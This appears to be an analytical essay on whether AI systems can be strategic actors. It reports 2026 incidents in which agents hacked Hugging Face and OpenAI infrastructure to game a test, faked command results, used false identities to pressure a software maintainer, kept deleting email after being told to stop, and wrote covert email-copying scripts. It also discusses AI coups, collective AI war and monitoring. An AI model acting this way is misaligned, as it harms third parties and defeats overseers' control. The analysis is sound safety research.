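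Moral agents are those who can bear duties and blame. Erskine argues that a machine would qualify only if its autonomy were "reflexive rather than merely reactive", meaning that it could evaluate and revise the code that guides it and act on reasons of its own. A strategic actor could lack this capacity. An AI system might pursue a goal that nobody intended and mislead anyone likely to interfere, without being able to ask whether the goal was worth pursuing. Governments would have to anticipate what such a system would do, but they could not sensibly blame it. The people who built and released it would remain responsible, and Erskine worries that people who mistake machines for moral agents will hold the wrong party responsible.

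Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that societies should grant AI systems legal personhood where it solves a practical problem. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can split up, so that people could, for instance, sue an AI system that had no right to vote. Lawmakers could do this without deciding whether the system is conscious. There is a precedent in maritime law, which lets claimants sue a ship itself and officials seize it, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, although a river, like a ship, does not make plans.

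Leibo and colleagues are especially concerned about an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harms someone, the victim may have nobody to sue, so they suggest that a court might hold the agent itself responsible and seize its money or software. Seizure could compensate the victim or stop the harm even if the agent can't reason strategically, but it could deter the agent only if the agent foresaw the seizure and changed its plans. When a court arrests a ship, by comparison, it puts pressure on an owner who can do both. An agent without an owner isn't necessarily a strategic actor, because it may still be carrying out a dead person's design.

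On 3 June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new legal category, the "non-human corporation", in a Financial Times article titled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself" (RealClearWorld, *Milei's AI Gamble*, 2026). AI agents or robots would operate these companies. According to Futurism, Milei wrote that human shareholders could take part but were not required. *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, quotes him describing systems that "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the Financial Times that governments must not give AI agents legal personhood.

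The bill was less radical than the article. CNA's July news analysis, *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, reports that each automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it and would be liable for damage caused by its AI. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires thought the original text allowed AI agents to sit on company boards in place of people, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*. The Senate could still change the text. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that when committee debate resumed in August, the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate said the bloc would seek to require responsible humans.

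On either reading, the company, not the program, would be the legal person. A company whose AI managers did exactly what its shareholders wanted would have full legal status though its software was still an instrument, while a program that had copied itself to stolen servers and was acting on its own goals would have none. The law could still matter indirectly, because an AI system that controlled a company would gain power from the company's ability to own property, sign contracts and hire people.

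### The proposal for a "fourth societal actor"

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that lawmakers keep forcing AI into older categories such as product, platform or infrastructure, and so overlook systems that have become centres of power themselves. They map how five kinds of power flow among the four actors to find where AI upsets the existing balance: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative (making and enforcing rules) and physical. They propose checks and balances among the four, modelled on the separation of powers and federalism, and limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies.

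The claim by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues is "functional, not ontological". AI systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and select the news that people see, with effects once associated with large institutions. The researchers consider this enough to make the systems actors, without any claim about personhood or consciousness. Their test is quite different from the four conditions above. A loan-scoring program could pass it, although the bank's wish to avoid bad debts may explain the program's decisions well enough, and a borrower who wants a different result would do better to lobby the bank or its regulator.

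They reply, in effect, that the outcomes of such systems cannot be fully predicted or fully attributed to any one person. That is a good reason to revise liability rules, but it does not make the systems actors, since traffic jams are also hard to predict and to blame on anyone. Their fourth actor is also a category rather than a single party. Rival companies' AI systems do not decide anything together, any more than "people" do, and a government could not negotiate with either group as a whole. The scheme may help lawmakers allocate power and accountability within a country, but it does not help anyone predict what a particular AI system will do in a crisis.

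### Goals that someone else supplied

The main objection to treating any AI system as a strategic actor is that its goals come from, and so belong to, the user who types a request or the company that chooses what to reward in training. Erskine takes a similar view of moral agency, holding that the plans and preferences guiding a machine remain those of its engineers, programmers and operators until the machine can reflect on them and change them independently.

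The objection is correct for many systems. If a user's goal predicts everything a system does, including steps the user never thought of, the system is an instrument, however clever it is. The trading algorithm is one example. The origin of a goal also matters a great deal in deciding who deserves blame.

But the objection assumes that the system's goal is the one somebody put there. Goldstein's account of training gives reasons to doubt this, since developers supply rewards and examples, and the system may learn a goal that merely coincided with their intentions during training. The developers caused such a goal and may be liable for its effects, but we cannot predict the system's behavior from their intentions.

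A goal that comes from outside can still be an actor's own. People get many of their ambitions from parents, schools and employers, but others still have to deal with them as people who hold those ambitions. Similarly, states gave the World Bank its mission, but it developed its own agenda.

An AI system can also keep pursuing a goal that its user no longer wants, even if the user supplied the goal deliberately and the system learned it correctly. Suppose someone instructs a system to raise as much money as possible for a cause and later loses faith in the cause. If the system were only his instrument, it would stop when he told it to. If it instead moved the money out of his reach because it expected him to cancel the campaign, his wishes would no longer explain its actions, even though the goal came from him. A government that wanted the money back could not recover it by persuading him.

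## Whether current AI systems meet the conditions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent has to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

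About 700 of these agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI gave them access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

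This incident and several smaller ones in 2026 let us apply the four conditions for a strategic actor to real systems.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without solving anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the break-in did nothing for their scores.

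Wijk and colleagues examined why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Most had several reasons. Of the 100, 97 joined to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 out of a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Another agent had assigned 25 of them to the work, and 21 joined to help other agents. The investigators used AI systems to sort the reasons and did not have time to check the results closely, so the exact counts are uncertain, but almost all the agents clearly had reasons related to the test.

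We predict the agents' behaviour much better if we assume that they wanted a passing mark by any route than if we assume that they wanted to do what OpenAI asked. OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit a specific flaw, and instructed them to use only that flaw. Wanting a passing mark also explains why they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer when they already had the flag. Nobody at OpenAI intended this goal, although it is close to the one the company set. AI researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

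The agents also seem to have had this goal before the test. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. If so, the agents already had a general tendency to pursue a high score when they started ExploitGym, and they might show it in other tasks as well.

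Some of their conduct is harder to explain this way. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. Many of them thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. But OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

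An agent that collects credentials for a group looks more like a party with its own agenda than an agent that cheats on a test does. But OpenAI trains its models to divide work among agents that share a task, and it believes this training carried over to settings where the agents were supposed to work alone, so that they cooperated out of habit. The records of this incident are not enough to determine whether the agents acted from habit or from a purpose of their own.

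The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran into a similar problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. A faulty prompt had led some of them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but this is only part of the explanation, because others behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

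### Experts on misaligned and vulnerable AI

The June 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their ratings. The 272 experts took part in late 2025, before these incidents. Those who rated misalignment estimated about a 17% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 9% chance if they took pragmatic precautions. The study counted as a catastrophe, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

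These figures do not give the probability that AI systems have goals of their own. A system with a badly chosen reward might cause a disaster without having any expectations about other parties, and an expert might think that current systems have goals but are too weak to do much damage.

The experts had more trouble when a question treated AI as something with interests. When asked who was responsible for risks to the welfare of AI systems, some took the question to be about harm to the systems and others took it to be about harm to people. The researchers left the welfare ratings out of their main figures, and their list of seven kinds of actor that might be vulnerable to AI risks included only human institutions and roles. The confusion shows that experts on AI risk lacked a shared way of thinking about an AI system as a separate party, although a being can deserve protection without being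 a strategic actor.

### Whether instructions explain the conduct

The Hugging Face agents understood what they were allowed to do. Wijk and colleagues scanned samples of 10 to 30 records and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Ethical doubts very rarely stopped agents, though a few refused to take part and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of the same model with similar instructions thus made opposite decisions, which makes it hard to attribute a single firm goal to the model.

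AISI's case is weaker evidence of independence because its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. The staff also could not establish when the agents realised they were dealing with real people, or whether the agents sometimes thought the scenario was fictional.

An agent that kept going after its task was over would more clearly meet the conditions. During the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents mostly accepted that their runs would end. Some passed their notes to others shortly before finishing, and one with a large budget left agreed to end its run early for an experiment. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a general wish to stay in operation.

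From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked servers. The independent investigation did not cover this, so we have less evidence about motive for the part of the incident that matters most to anyone who suspects that the agents wanted control for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this a loss of control over a big part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. But he said the agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had asked them to do well in an exam, and they went to steal information that would help.

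Reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest that agents often exceed their authority, for different reasons. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October study in which researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found that agents did so in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. It also describes a February incident in which Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent to her email and told it to suggest what to delete, then wait for her approval. The agent started deleting emails and continued despite her orders to stop. Her rule had apparently been lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule, so its account is a poor guide to what went wrong.

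That was a failure to keep track of instructions, and an analyst can explain it without assuming a hidden goal. The same is true of a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 downloaded data from a real business and deleted records there. Staff had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, and the business had a name similar to that of the fictional target.

In another case, the agents' instructions caused most of the trouble. On 20 October, about 40 agents began to probe the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a mathematics test. Nobody had told them to attack the site, but Trajectory Labs, a research company, had asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist and had repeatedly told them never to stop. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Epoch AI later counted 36,411 requests in three hours.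 When the experimenters moved the agents to a local copy of the site, some noticed and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm.

Other disclosures are harder to classify. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic's agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form that they had been told not to submit. Submitting the form clearly violated instructions, but we cannot infer the agent's goal from that alone. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which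 are hidden commands that outsiders plant in material an agent reads.

The email scripts look least like excessive pursuit of an assigned task, since it is hard to see what task would require them. But they are a single case, no email left the system, and no aim behind them is known. A pattern of such cases, all serving the same unassigned goal, would be much stronger evidence of independence than the 19.2% figure, which combines excessive pursuit of assigned tasks with forgetfulness and error.

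### Anticipating other parties

The agents that planned around the ExploitGym scorer are a borderline case of strategic reasoning, because the scorer was a program. But they treated it as an opponent that would read their records, and several studied how to falsify those records. More than 7% of the records contain faked command results, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the full report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

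In a clearer example, from an AISI run, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, which meant persuading its volunteer maintainers. It looked up the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer still refused the code. The agent's steps make sense only as responses to what a particular person was likely to believe.

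The Hugging Face agents also anticipated one another. When the agent responsible for a shared file disappeared, another announced a countdown so that others could object, and replaced the file only after nobody did. After an accidental impersonation, at least 19 agents published keys that let others verify who had written a message. But their judgement was uneven. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when a fellow agent wrote "GO", as if that agent could authorise it. Whether such a loose group could count as one party is a separate question.

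Experiments with simulated conflicts test the same ability more directly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recall that the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne was once sceptical, arguing in 2018 that AI relied on pattern recognition and was therefore poorly suited to tasks that require empathy and an understanding of context. He returned to the subject in 2024. He thought a machine that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

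Payne's later experiments give a more favourable picture of AI's abilities. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. They varied how likely the game was to end after each round, and analysed nearly 32,000 written explanations of the models' moves. The models reasoned about how long the game might last and what their opponent would do. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even in tournaments where they did badly as a result.

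For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes signalled intentions that they did not mean to follow, and none ever chose to give in. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) used five older models to run eight simulated states. All five showed some escalation but rarely used nuclear weapons. The scenarios and available moves differed, so the two studies do not show that newer models are more warlike.

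In both crisis simulations, the researchers supplied the roles and the conflict, and nobody could get hurt. A model may escalate because it was trained on many histories and novels in which leaders do so, or because it takes the exercise for a game. The results are weak evidence of what the same model would do with real weapons, and no evidence of whether it would have any reason of its own to fight. But they show that models can reason about an opponent's beliefs when asked. In AISI's case, an agent used this ability against a real person without being asked.

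### Power on borrowed computers

The Hugging Face agents found 14 sets of exposed login details, ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and within two days had the equivalent of administrator access to several of its clusters. No person directed the work, which lasted for days because agents nearing the end of their runs passed on what they knew. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began, although another team had seen signs of unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. When it came to access to computer systems, the agents clearly had enough power that both companies would have done better to anticipate them.

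They had this power under unusually permissive conditions, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. In later tests on the same tasks, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both estimates are OpenAI's own, and it made them after the breach, when it had a good idea of what to look for.

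The agents also depended on people for almost everything they used. OpenAI supplied their computers, running time and tasks, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI later stopped the remaining runs and quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm. In the software project, a single attentive volunteer kept out the malicious code.

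US banks are trying to preserve this dependence. *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Reuters, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who describe limits on how long agents may run and which systems they can reach, and stricter control over passwords. Some banks also have plans for continuing to operate if they have to shut an agent down. They need these plans because all the major US banks now use agents, including in payments and wealth management, and shutting down an agent that a firm relies on disrupts the firm's work.

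Investigators face a milder version of the same problem. Wijk and colleagues had more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Relying on an AI system to find out what AI systems had done could give that system power if it had any reason to mislead the investigators.

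### How far each condition holds

The agents of 2026 partly meet the goal condition. Assuming that they want a passing score predicts their behaviour better than their instructions do, and training seems to have made this a general tendency. But the tendency still depends on there being a test or task, and there is no good evidence yet that an agent has a stable aim it pursues regardless of what people ask it to do.

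Current AI systems meet the condition of strategic reasoning. The AISI agent's attempt to manipulate a maintainer would be enough by itself to show this, and the simulations suggest that the ability is common among leading models. Poor judgement does not disqualify them, since governments also misread their opponents and still count as strategic actors.

Current AI systems meet the power condition in computer networks, at least for a few days and against defenders who are not watching. They cannot yet keep themselves running against the wishes of the people who own the computers.

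Of the four conditions, independence has the weakest support. Most of the incidents involve an agent that broke rules to finish an assigned task, lost track of its instructions or mistook its target. The agents that gathered credentials for the group went further, and OpenAI's unexplained email scripts may be another such case. The events of 13 to 19 July matter most here, because this judgement would change if an independent investigation found that those agents wanted control of OpenAI's systems for some purpose beyond the test.

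## Which entity is the actor: a copy, a model, a group of agents or an organisation

A strategic model starts with a list of players. For a war between states, the list is usually easy to write because each side has a government that can order its army to fight or stop, though treating that government as a single mind is a simplification. AI systems are much harder to list because one trained model can run in thousands of copies at once, those copies can start others, and systems from several companies can work on the same job.

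*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets Anthropic's Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on another company's model. A group of small, cheap agents also probes nearby routers. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the agent that approved the connection. An investigator could count one AI party, or 18, or dozens.

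The number of AI systems hardly matters if the investigator only wants to find a person to hold liable. But Arbel and colleagues want the law to deter AI systems directly, which requires sorting them into lasting units with coherent goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty cares nothing for her sister, no punishment will deter Betty. Now suppose that both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty has done, and may transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. Punishing only the guilty twin works if the twins have separate goals, but if they share one, the court has to punish both.

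For a strategic model, this suggests first counting the separate goals, then asking whether systems that share a goal can act on it together.

### One running copy

The smallest candidate for the actor is one running copy of a model, working on a single conversation or task. Philosophers call this a virtual instance because it does not correspond to any particular machine. Successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many conversations at once (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*).

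A copy's continuity comes from its context, which contains the instructions it has received and a record of what it has done. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a transcript and a set of weights are not enough to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that at each step the model also draws on stored results of its earlier internal processing, which carry much more information than the words do. They are debating whether a copy could be a mind, but a strategic analyst needs only the weaker claim that a copy usually keeps the same task and plan from one step to the next.

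A plan sometimes outlasts the copy that made it. The LessWrong post *different senses in which two ais can be the same* considers copies that share a searchable store of notes. These copies might count as a single AI because the notes let them build up common knowledge and plans. The Hugging Face agents similarly left notes for others before their runs ended. A single conversation can also involve more than one actor, because a service may switch models halfway through and some prompts radically change a model's behaviour.

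### All copies of a model

Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so if training gave one of them an unintended goal, the others may well have it too. They may also recognise one another's signals more easily. These similarities may lead analysts to treat the whole model as a single actor.

Whether copies of a model with the same goal count as one actor depends on what the goal refers to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical goals from symmetric ones. Teammates who win or lose together have identical goals, while two people who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals and are rivals.

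If each copy of a model wants to finish its own task, the copies have different goals even though they have the same weights. Two copies working for rival bidders at an auction would want opposite outcomes. If every copy instead wanted as many tasks finished as possible, whichever copy finished them, the copies would share a goal. The Hugging Face agents each seem to have wanted a passing mark of their own, but one agent's pass did not hurt the others. Agents with separate goals could therefore have helped each other, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they shared a goal.

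Copies may disagree about what counts as their own survival. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compared versions of five models that identified with different things, such as the weights or the running instance. In one model, the version that identified with its weights objected to interference with an instance in 28% of responses, compared with 95% for the version that identified with the instance. The models were only answering questions and might act differently under a real threat, but their answers suggest that training or instructions can change which entity a system tries to protect.

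The actor could also be larger than a single copy but smaller than the whole model. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly "evil" persona that appears in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin consider a view on which all the copies that share a persona form one individual, separate from copies of the same model that do not. The Hugging Face agents' split over the attack is another reason to look at units smaller than the model.

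*The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to a grove of genetically identical aspens. Whether a cutting planted elsewhere still belongs to the grove depends on why one is asking. A strategic analyst wants to predict how the parties will respond to one another, which narrows down which entities could count as the actor.

### How the choice of unit changes a prediction

In an invented example, a company runs 100 copies of a model, each with its own task. Any copy could take computing power without permission, which would be worth 10 points to it, where points measure progress toward its goals. The company catches half of all attempts, and each time it takes back the computing power and shuts down the copy responsible.

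In the first case, each copy cares only about finishing its own task, which is worth 30 points. An attempt to take the computing power has an equal chance of gaining 10 points or losing 30, for an average loss of 10, so the copies don't try.

The result changes if the copies care about the total work they all do. If the company shuts one down, another takes over its task, and they lose 2 points from the delay. An attempt then has an even chance of gaining 10 points or losing 2, an average gain of 4. Every copy tries it, although the punishment and the chance of getting caught are the same as before.

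The company could instead threaten to withdraw the whole model after any theft. This would deter copies with a common goal, since they could lose all 100 tasks. It would not further deter a copy that cares only about its own task. If that copy had nearly finished, with only 5 points left to lose, it would take the computing power under either threat.

Attempts to reassure AI systems also depend on which entity is the actor. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models might otherwise act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise won't prevent this if the agent with something to lose is a conversation or a swarm rather than a model.

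### Correlated behaviour and coordination

Thousands of copies of a model might misbehave on the same day without having planned it. Their behaviour is correlated if knowing what one copy does helps to predict what the others do, as with drivers who all stop at a red light. They coordinate if each adjusts its choice to what it expects or hears from the others in order to reach a joint result, as when a convoy stops on its leader's signal.

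Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. For copies of a model, training is an obvious common cause. Hammond and colleagues also expect a small number of models to power many AI agents, which would then share flaws and biases and could fail together.

Games in which players need to do different things help to show whether the actor is a copy or the model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports experiments covering about 53,000 games. When two copies of a model did best by choosing the same option, they tended to converge on it. When they needed to choose differently, they still tended to make the same choice, because they had the same information, reasoned in the same way and had no signal to tell them who should do what. Good results in pairs did not carry over reliably to teams.

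Larger groups had similar trouble in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). In additional tests with several models, groups of ten agents, each with little information about the others, made guesses that were combined into one result. Most groups guessed too high, then too low, and kept overcorrecting. The agents often noticed the pattern in their written reasoning but failed to divide the work. An observer who saw only that the ten agents changed their guesses together might have taken them for a disciplined team.

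These agents had little or no chance to talk. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents with the same goal can solve most such problems if one announces what it will do and the rest follow, since none of them gains by lying. The Hugging Face agents, which could exchange messages, divided work among themselves.

Copies might also cooperate without communicating or sharing a goal. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each copy may reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so if it cooperates, the other will too. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning and others reject it. If the copies did cooperate this way, they would still be two players with separate interests, but an analysis that left out their similarity would wrongly predict that both would defect.

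The distinction matters to a government facing a wave of attacks by AI systems. If a shared flaw caused the attacks, there would be no leader to negotiate with and a concession to one copy would not influence the others, so the obvious remedy would be to repair the model. If the copies were coordinating, the government would also have to consider how they would respond to the repair, and it might do better to cut their communications first. It could learn which was happening by stopping a few copies and watching whether the rest changed their plans.

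### Groups of different models

Systems from different companies do not share weights, so something else has to unite them, such as a joint task, messages or the threat of punishment. Developers can deliberately create some of this unity, for example by having two different models take turns in one conversation and giving them a single reward for the result.

Differences in training can keep a group of agents from coordinating even when they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. The two conventions require drivers to make way for emergency vehicles on opposite sides of the road. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, across 529 pairings of models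 in four games, models that represent information in similar ways cooperated more. If that holds outside games, AI systems might tend to form alliances with closely related systems.

Like a government, a group of AI systems may acquire a goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each bot only filters content or tries to keep people engaged. In early 2025 they knew of no real case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The Hugging Face agents are the closest candidate since then, but nearly all of them ran on one model.

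### Collective action without an AI government

Goldstein describes how AI systems with separate interests could come to act together. They might begin with strikes at companies that employ AI workers and then pool resources for something that benefits them all, such as research on AI capabilities. Later they could vote on common decisions and jointly pay for AI police forces to protect them from hostile people and rogue AI systems. Those forces might grow until they could resist a small state and collect taxes. Alternatively, very large AI corporations that protected the interests of AI systems might become powerful enough to rival states.

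Each step is easier for systems with a common goal. A copy that wants only to finish its own task loses by striking, so it would rather keep working while others strike. Workers and taxpayers face the same temptation, which is why unions and governments use sanctions. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could punish those who refuse to cooperate with cyberattacks. But somebody has to organise the punishment, and the systems would need to trust them.

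Arbel and colleagues think that property could unite AI systems. They propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run, with a digital certificate that proves which actions are the company's. They expect its AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because the managers would need money and computing power to pursue those goals. Companies that chose badly would waste their resources and fail, leaving those that behaved like single agents. This tendency is plausible, but human companies survive for decades with quarrelling departments, and nobody has tested whether AI managers can judge one another's goals. A-corps would give claimants a party to sue, but they would also give AI systems a way to organise, and large AI corporations are one of the ways Goldstein himself thinks a rival AI power could arise.

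Goldstein argues that war between AI and humanity does not require an AI government. Most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war deaths, and poorly coordinated AI systems could fight as guerrillas inside existing states. He thinks they would have the best chance in states with weak institutions, where a victory might produce an AI state. In his view, the structure of the game matters more than whether the player is one superintelligent agent, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems.

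Goldstein is right that fighting does not require a government. But in the invented example above, the copies' relation to one another determined what each had to lose, and therefore which game they were playing. That relation also affects whether anyone on the AI side could agree to a ceasefire. Thousands of separate systems that attacked people for separate reasons might meet his definition of war, which is large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of a goal. But a model with only two players, AI and humanity, would describe such a war badly.

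### Organisations and coups

A state or company that uses AI can usually count as one player, with its AI systems as some of its tools. But advanced AI could change who within the organisation controls what it does. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a few people, or even one, might seize a state by using future AI systems more capable than the best human experts.

Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. A head of state who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their support. It would then be more accurate than it is now to treat the state as a single actor, because fewer people could oppose its leader from within.

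An AI company's chief executive could also have its systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation might later control military robots. An analyst who counted the army as a single actor would then be wrong, since its robots would obey the chief executive. A small group might instead keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons or hack into the army's robots. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

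In these scenarios the plotters are the strategic actors and the AI systems remain instruments. Other people could try to deter, bargain with or arrest the plotters, but there would be no point in offering terms to the AI systems.

Forethought also considers plotters who use AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. Such a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. An analyst who counted only the plotters as actors might predict the coup but miss the AI takeover that followed.

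## Delegation to AI systems and agency slack

Plotters who rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal have much the same problem as an employer who cannot see what the staff are doing. Economists study this problem in principal-agent theory, where the agent is whoever carries out the principal's task, whether a lawyer, a manager, a civil servant or a piece of software. Human agents like these behave in ways that fall between a perfect instrument and an independent party, and many AI systems may do the same.

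### Hidden action and hidden information

Delegation is costly partly because the principal cannot see everything the agent does, a problem economists call hidden action or moral hazard. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine. The mine brings in $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't, and hard work raises his chance of finding it from one in three to two in three. The owner sees the gold but not the effort. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he takes it easy and the owner expects to make $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold is just enough to make him work hard, and the owner then expects to make about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

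The other source of trouble is hidden information, or adverse selection, where the agent knows something about itself that the principal cannot check before the deal. The usual example is a used car whose seller knows its faults. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a middling price, so owners of good cars stop selling. A company choosing an AI system has a similar problem if a badly trained system can look like a good one during testing. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike the car's seller, may be unable to predict its own behavior in unfamiliar situations.

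In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling, economists who studied company managers, gave the standard account of the costs of delegation. Their "agency costs" include what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains because the agent still does not act exactly as the principal would like. Reducing that remaining loss usually requires more spending on the other two. Some loss is therefore normal in any delegation, and a few unwanted acts by an AI system are not enough to show that delegating to it was a mistake.

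### Slack in international organisations

Political scientists have applied principal-agent theory to bodies such as the World Bank, whose principals are states. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines agency slack as independent action by an agent that its principal does not want. It can be shirking, where the agent makes less effort than it should, or slippage, where the agent moves policy away from what the principal wants and towards its own preferences. Slack differs from autonomy, which is the room for independent action that remains once the principal has set up its controls. An organisation may have a great deal of autonomy and use it as its members wish.

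The same terms fit the Hugging Face agents fairly well. OpenAI's controls allowed both shirking, when agents faked the results of small tests, and slipping, when agents gave up their tasks to collect credentials for the group.

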